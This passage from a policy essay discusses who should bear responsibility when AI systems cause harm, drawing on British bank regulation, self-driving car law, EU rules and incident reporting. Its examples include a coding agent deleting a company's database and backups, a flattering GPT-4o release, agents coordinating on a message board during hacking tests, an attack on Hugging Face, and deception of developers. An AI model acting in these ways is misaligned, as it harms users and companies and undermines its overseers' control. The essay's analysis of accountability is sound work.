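In many cases, several parties could each have taken precautions against the harm. Kumar and colleagues mention a coding agent that deleted a company's entire database and its backups in 2026. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude inside another firm's coding tool, and the company had given it access. Anthropic could have trained the model to be more cautious, the toolmaker could have required confirmation before a deletion, and the company could have kept a backup out of the agent's reach. A contract that puts the whole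 loss on one of them weakens the others' reasons to take precautions.

### Paying from a common fund

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, argue that human and machine contributions are now so entangled that courts can't separate them. They propose that the law stop trying to trace harms to particular contributors and instead adopt strict liability for whole enterprises or no-fault schemes.

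The three-change example partly supports them. The company knows the result of every combination, yet no way of dividing the 18 replies is uniquely correct, so better evidence alone will not solve the problem. But courts can often answer the simpler question of whether the harm would have happened without a particular company's product. It would be a mistake to abandon that question because the finer division is arbitrary.

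Hilbert suggests several existing schemes as models. One is Superfund, the American programme for cleaning up toxic waste, which he describes as making each polluter liable for its share unless it can show otherwise. Courts have often been stricter, holding a polluter liable for the whole clean-up unless it can show a reasonable way of dividing the harm. In the chatbot case, the supplier of C would find it hard to show such a division, because most of C's effect depends on the other changes.

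Superfund still makes polluters pay, but the American vaccine programme spreads the cost more widely by taxing each dose 75 cents for every disease the vaccine prevents. People with certain injuries can claim from the fund without proving that anyone was careless, and for some injuries the programme presumes that the vaccine was the cause. Hilbert notes that about 60 percent of awards come from settlements in which the government makes no finding on causation. A similar fund for chatbots could help people whose illness might have had several causes, and pay them much sooner than a court would.

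The main drawback of sharing payments among developers is that it weakens deterrence. Suppose testing combinations of changes would cost a developer $300,000 a year and prevent $2 million in harm. A developer that has to pay for all the harm it causes will run the tests. If ten developers of equal size share all payments equally, the same tests reduce its payments by only $200,000, so it has a financial reason to skip them. If all ten skip them, they save $3 million on testing and cause $20 million in harm.

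Vaccine makers face this problem too, but regulators examine a vaccine before anyone can sell it. Chatbots need no comparable approval in the United States, so a flat tax would weaken one of the few financial pressures on developers to test them. A fund that settles claims without investigating what went wrong would also uncover none of the internal evidence that lawsuits reveal.

A fund can restore some of the pressure by charging developers more when their products lead to more claims, as American workers' compensation insurers do with large employers after accidents. This requires some attribution, but much less, because the fund only has to know which company's chatbot was involved, not how much of the harm came from A, B or C.

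It could also pay victims promptly and then recover the money from any developer that had been careless. For the company in the example, that would mean finding out whether anyone had tested the three changes together. A dated test record would show this far more cheaply than retraining the model would.

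## Assigning responsibility before anything goes wrong

A record of who tested what exists only if someone was given the job of keeping it. Courts and compensation funds divide responsibility after a harm, but a company can assign role responsibility beforehand by deciding who must take care of each task. It can do this even for behaviour that nobody will choose, because people still choose the score, the tests and when to release.

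The company with five versions of a chatbot could have put one person in charge of the approval score, including finding out what else it might reward. It could have put a second in charge of testing the finished version with every change combined, and a third in charge of deciding whether to release it. If version E had still reached users, nobody would have to prove that any of the three wanted or foresaw the flattery. It would be enough to ask whether the first had looked for side effects of the score, whether the second had run the test, and what the third had known when deciding to release it.

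If a rule automatically releases the version with the highest score, whoever keeps that rule in force can be held responsible for the release. Role responsibility is harder to justify for faults that come from a random seed and don't affect the score. The person in charge of testing can be expected to compare several training runs, but not to find every fault.

A committee is a poor substitute for one release owner. In the earlier vote by three reviewers, the committee launched a model that every member would have refused. One person who heard all three objections would have seen that no reviewer supported the launch. But one person can make a bad decision that nobody checks, so it is safer to let several people stop a launch and require one named person to approve it.

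### What the post needs

The release owner needs information, the authority to stop a launch, enough time, and a record of the reasons. OpenAI's two incidents show what can happen when some of these are missing.

On 7 July 2026, some responders at OpenAI knew about the agents' message board, but the leaders responsible for incidents did not. A release owner who receives only a summary of the test results can miss a problem in the same way. She needs to see the results themselves, and her colleagues should have a duty to tell her about their doubts.

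The Model Behavior team had enough information to object to the flattering version of GPT-4o but no authority to stop its release. A release owner who can only advise may take the blame for launches she opposed. Her authority to stop launches should also cover large internal tests, because most of the attack on Hugging Face came from a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

The time needed for review is easy to overlook. Suppose she approves 30 small changes a week and reads 100 conversations for each. At two minutes a conversation, that takes 100 hours a week, so she will soon be approving changes without reading the conversations. If the company combines the changes into one release, reading 100 conversations takes less than three and a half hours, and she reads what users will get. Reading even 20 replies from version E would have given her a 99 percent chance of seeing at least one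 that flattered.

The record should show what the owner saw, who objected and why she went ahead. Without it, nobody can later tell a reasonable risk from carelessness, and a careful owner can't defend herself. Claimants may use the record against the company, which gives its lawyers a reason to keep detail out of it. A regulator could counter this by requiring companies to keep such a record.

### Senior managers in British banks

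British banks have worked under rules of this kind since 2016. After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, a parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had escaped accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. It concluded that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere", a line that the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) quotes in explaining the rules that followed.

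Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and each bank keeps a map of who is in charge of what. According to *Reforming Bank Culture* (Hickman, 2023), the rules list 21 responsibilities, each of which should go to one individual. Regulators approve senior managers before they start. Managers must take reasonable steps to prevent problems in their area, but they are not automatically at fault when something goes wrong.

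#### Whether it changed anything

In the Prudential Regulation Authority's survey, 94 percent of senior managers and 96 percent of firms said the regime had changed behaviour for the better. The regulator advises caution about these figures because firms were answering their own supervisor. An independent survey of bank employees found a smaller change. The share who agreed that senior leaders in their organisation took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, rose from 58 percent in 2016 to 66 percent in 2019. The survey had no comparison group, so other reforms after the crisis may explain some of the rise.

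The interviews in *Accountability in UK Financial Services* (Hickman and Brener, 2024) are more mixed. Some industry insiders saw more careful decisions and clearer records, while others saw managers calling in lawyers and avoiding risk to protect themselves. Most interviewees did not think the regime had made it harder to recruit.

Australia introduced similar rules for bank executives. Sheedy and Canestrari‐Soh (2023), in *Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?*, combined a survey with 41 interviews in 15 organisations and found that executives who felt more accountable managed risks more diligently. Macquarie University's *Banking anti-misconduct rules bring bosses into line* reports that the main drawback was the paperwork and that there was little sign of excessive fear. Both studies rely mostly on what people in the industry say about themselves, so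 they are better evidence that the rules changed how managers work than that the rules prevented any particular harm.

Penalties have been rare. In about four and a half years, firms notified the Prudential Regulation Authority of disciplinary action against senior managers only 16 times, across about 7,850 senior posts. By January 2023 Hickman could find only one successful enforcement case under the regime, and the fine was a fraction of the manager's yearly pay. She notes that this could mean either that the regime prevents misconduct or that regulators don't enforce it.

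#### A named manager put to the test

In April 2018, TSB, a bank with 5.2 million customers, moved its data to a new computer platform. The platform failed immediately, and the bank did not return to normal until December. Carlos Abarca, the chief information officer, had assured the board that the main supplier was ready. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority found that he had not made sure the bank had enough evidence for this and fined him £81,620, reduced from £116,600 because he agreed to settle.

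The regulator penalised Abarca for something he controlled, assuring the board without enough evidence from the supplier, rather than for every fault in the platform. Having a named manager did not protect the bank, which regulators had already fined £48.65 million, almost 600 times Abarca's penalty.

An AI developer could copy the division of duties, but two of the conditions that support it in banking are missing. Banks need a licence, so a regulator can refuse an unsuitable manager, while American AI developers generally need no licence to release a model. Bank supervisors also have a clearer idea of what counts as reasonable steps than a supervisor of AI developers would.

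The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) aims to halve the regime's administrative burden. It would keep senior managers individually accountable but remove from statute the yearly certification of staff below them and the detailed provisions on statements of responsibilities. Regulators could still impose such requirements in their own rules. Some of those consulted warned that cutting the number of senior roles too far would leave gaps or overload the remaining managers.

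### The company behind a self-driving car

Britain also has a law for self-driving vehicles, the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. It requires every authorised vehicle to have an "authorised self-driving entity" with general responsibility for keeping the vehicle safe and legal. The entity must have a good reputation, sound finances and the competence to do the job. A public register must record its identity, so an injured person does not have to work out which company in the supply chain was in charge.

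The person in the driving seat is generally not criminally liable for how the car drives itself, but they can lose that protection if the car signals them to take over and they fail to do so in time. This should prevent some operators from becoming moral crumple zones. It would not have protected Rafaela Vasquez because, under the Act, a car does not count as driving itself if somebody is monitoring it in order to intervene immediately.

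The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* also removes the need to find a guilty mind in the software. A vehicle commits a "traffic infraction" if it does something that would be an offence or incur a penalty charge if a person were in control. Anyone applying this test must assume that nothing can be proved about that imaginary driver's mental state. After an infraction, the government can restrict, suspend or withdraw the vehicle's authorisation.

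Regulations may require the company to nominate an individual, with that person's consent, to be responsible for safety information. If the company gives the government false safety information or withholds what it must provide, the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* makes the nominated person guilty too, unless they prove that they took all reasonable precautions. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Other senior managers are guilty only if they consented to the offence or connived in it.

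Most of this is not yet in force, so there is no evidence yet on how well the law works. Full implementation is expected in the second half of 2027, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The part on permits for automated passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026).

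Blycha and colleagues propose a register for AI agents in general that would tie each agent to at least one identified legal person. They point out that current technical standards can confirm that an agent has permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it. A register would help a company that deals openly with another firm's agent. It would help the victim of a break-in less, because an intruding agent need not show its registration. It would also identify a company but not who inside it was in charge.

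### Duties on AI developers

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system that includes an accountability framework. This framework must set out the responsibilities of "the management and other staff", according to the European Commission's *Article 17*. The provider writes the framework, and the article doesn't require that any individual be able to stop a release, so a company could comply on paper and still leave its release owner without that authority. The standards body BSI says a new European standard, EN 18286, can help companies define these responsibilities.

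Article 25 divides duties between companies. The vendor of the exam-monitoring software described earlier would normally be the provider, since software that monitors students for cheating during tests is on the Act's high-risk list. The vendor and its facial-recognition supplier must agree in writing on the information and technical access the vendor needs. A university that only uses the software is a deployer, but it becomes the provider if it puts its own name on the system or substantially modifies it. These rules should help each company learn more about the rest of the supply chain. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that disclosure duties still do not solve the problem of many hands, and that AI agents widen the differences in what each company knows.

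Neither article applies yet. In June 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. Even then, the rules will not cover most ordinary chatbots, because whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended use. Many agents also fall outside the category, according to Gardhouse and colleagues. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have separate duties, and signatories to a voluntary code of practice agree to define who is responsible for severe risks at every level of their organisation.

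#### Reporting incidents

American states have concentrated on making large developers report safety incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the act applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a first violation can cost up to $1 million.

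Reporting duties are useful only if they cover the right events. In California, a loss of control counts as critical if it causes death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would probably have to qualify under the clause on models that deceive their developer. OpenAI could dispute that it does. A Californian report must include the incident's date, a description, the reason it qualifies and whether it arose from internal use. It need not include who approved the test or what they knew. A state could also require this information without publishing it.

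### What developers have changed

Four days after it began to withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o, OpenAI promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before every launch. It committed to blocking launches over concerns about deception or personality, among other things, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good", and said that testers' impressions could be enough to block one. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before launch. These changes addressed the decision that had gone wrong, but OpenAI did not say who would give this approval.

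In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, which quoted the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. This is good evidence that a model's behaviour can now stop a launch at OpenAI, but weaker evidence that a few testers' unease would be enough, because here the company had test results to rely on.

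The 2025 promise also applied only to launches. It would not have stopped anyone from restarting the hacking tests on 7 July 2026, because OpenAI was not launching anything.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have since given outside evaluators internal access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can insist on narrow redactions but can't veto their reports. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

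Anthropic compares its assessors to the examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison is fair as far as information goes, but bank examiners work for a regulator that can give orders, while these assessors can only publish their findings and rely on others to act. Having assessors makes a release owner more important, because without one it may be unclear who has to respond to their warnings.

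### Getting people to speak

A release owner needs colleagues to admit mistakes, which they may not do if they expect punishment. Many software companies therefore hold blameless post-mortems, meetings where staff examine how a failure happened and assume that everyone acted reasonably on what they knew. This practice seems to conflict with a regime under which a manager can be fined or a nominated person sent to prison.

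Aviation has dealt with this conflict for half a century. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided crashing on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's. The American aviation regulator then set up a reporting scheme, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA took over the reports and began removing names from them. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless it involved a crime or an accident.

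Denmark offers a clearer before-and-after comparison. A 2001 law protected aviation staff from punishment for incidents they reported promptly, except in cases such as gross negligence, and made it an offence not to report. Reports from air traffic controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Controllers were now reporting events they had previously kept to themselves, though the new duty to report, rather than the protection from punishment, may explain part of the rise.

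In a study published in 1996, the organisational researcher Amy Edmondson compared eight hospital nursing units and expected the better-led ones to have fewer recorded medication errors. They had more, apparently because their nurses felt safer admitting mistakes. A regulator that judged AI developers by the number of incidents they reported could therefore punish the most candid developers.

These examples suggest protecting people who report a slip, but not those who decide to ignore the report. An engineer at OpenAI who noticed the message board in May and reported it should have had nothing to fear. A manager who read that report and restarted the tests anyway would have made a deliberate decision and should have to justify it. It is harder to decide how much protection to give a release owner who discovers her own mistake after a launch. Prompt disclosure should count strongly in her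 favour, but complete immunity would remove much of the point of having a release owner.

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* provides for inspectors who look for the causes of incidents and have no role in establishing blame or liability. Other officials can compel a company's staff to answer questions, but prosecutors generally can't use those answers against the person who gave them, except in prosecutions for giving false information or withholding it. METR's staff, by contrast, had to negotiate with OpenAI over what they could ask.

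Sanctions can also protect people who speak up. The one penalty Hickman counted went to Jes Staley, who tried to identify a whistleblower while he was chief executive of Barclays. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime* reports that, three years after the regime began, a review by the regulator found many banks trying to make it safer to challenge decisions. Penalties for senior people evidently need not silence everyone below them, though the review does not show how well the banks' efforts worked.

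### A scapegoat appointed in advance?

Critics could say that naming an owner only makes it easier to find a scapegoat. A company could appoint a release manager, ignore her until a model causes harm, and then dismiss her. Nobody above her would have to explain the deadline or growth target that made it unrealistic for her to refuse to release the model.

A scapegoat takes the blame for something they could not have prevented, and some posts would fit that description. But a release owner with real authority can prevent a launch, and she knows beforehand what others will expect of her. She should be at fault only if she failed to take reasonable steps. If the harm could not have been discovered, or colleagues hid the evidence from her, she has a good defence, and her own record will help to prove it. Vasquez had no comparable say over Uber's software or staffing.

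The post must also not reduce anyone else's responsibility. Regulators fined TSB as well as Abarca, and a company should still have to compensate people it harms. If an executive sets a deadline that makes testing impossible, the executive is still responsible even if the release owner signs off. The release owner should be able to take her objection to the board, and the record should show who overruled her.

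Under the Automated Vehicles Act, the company has a defence if it proves that it took all reasonable precautions, but a court must ignore that defence when deciding whether the nominated individual is guilty. The individual has to prove their own diligence separately. A company could therefore be acquitted while its nominee is convicted, for example if the company had good procedures and the nominee neglected them. That may be fair, but people should read this part of the law before they agree to be nominated.

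How a release owner is paid also helps show whether the post carries real authority. If her bonus depends on how many users return each day, she loses money whenever she stops a popular but flattering model. Banks must defer part of senior managers' variable pay for years so that they can reduce it if a risk later materialises. Between 2014 and 2018, firms reported nearly 400 events that led them to cut a responsible person's pay, though the Prudential Regulation Authority found no clear sign that the senior managers regime had added to the cuts. A developer could defer part of its release owner's bonus in the same way, and pay it in full when she had stopped a launch for good reason.
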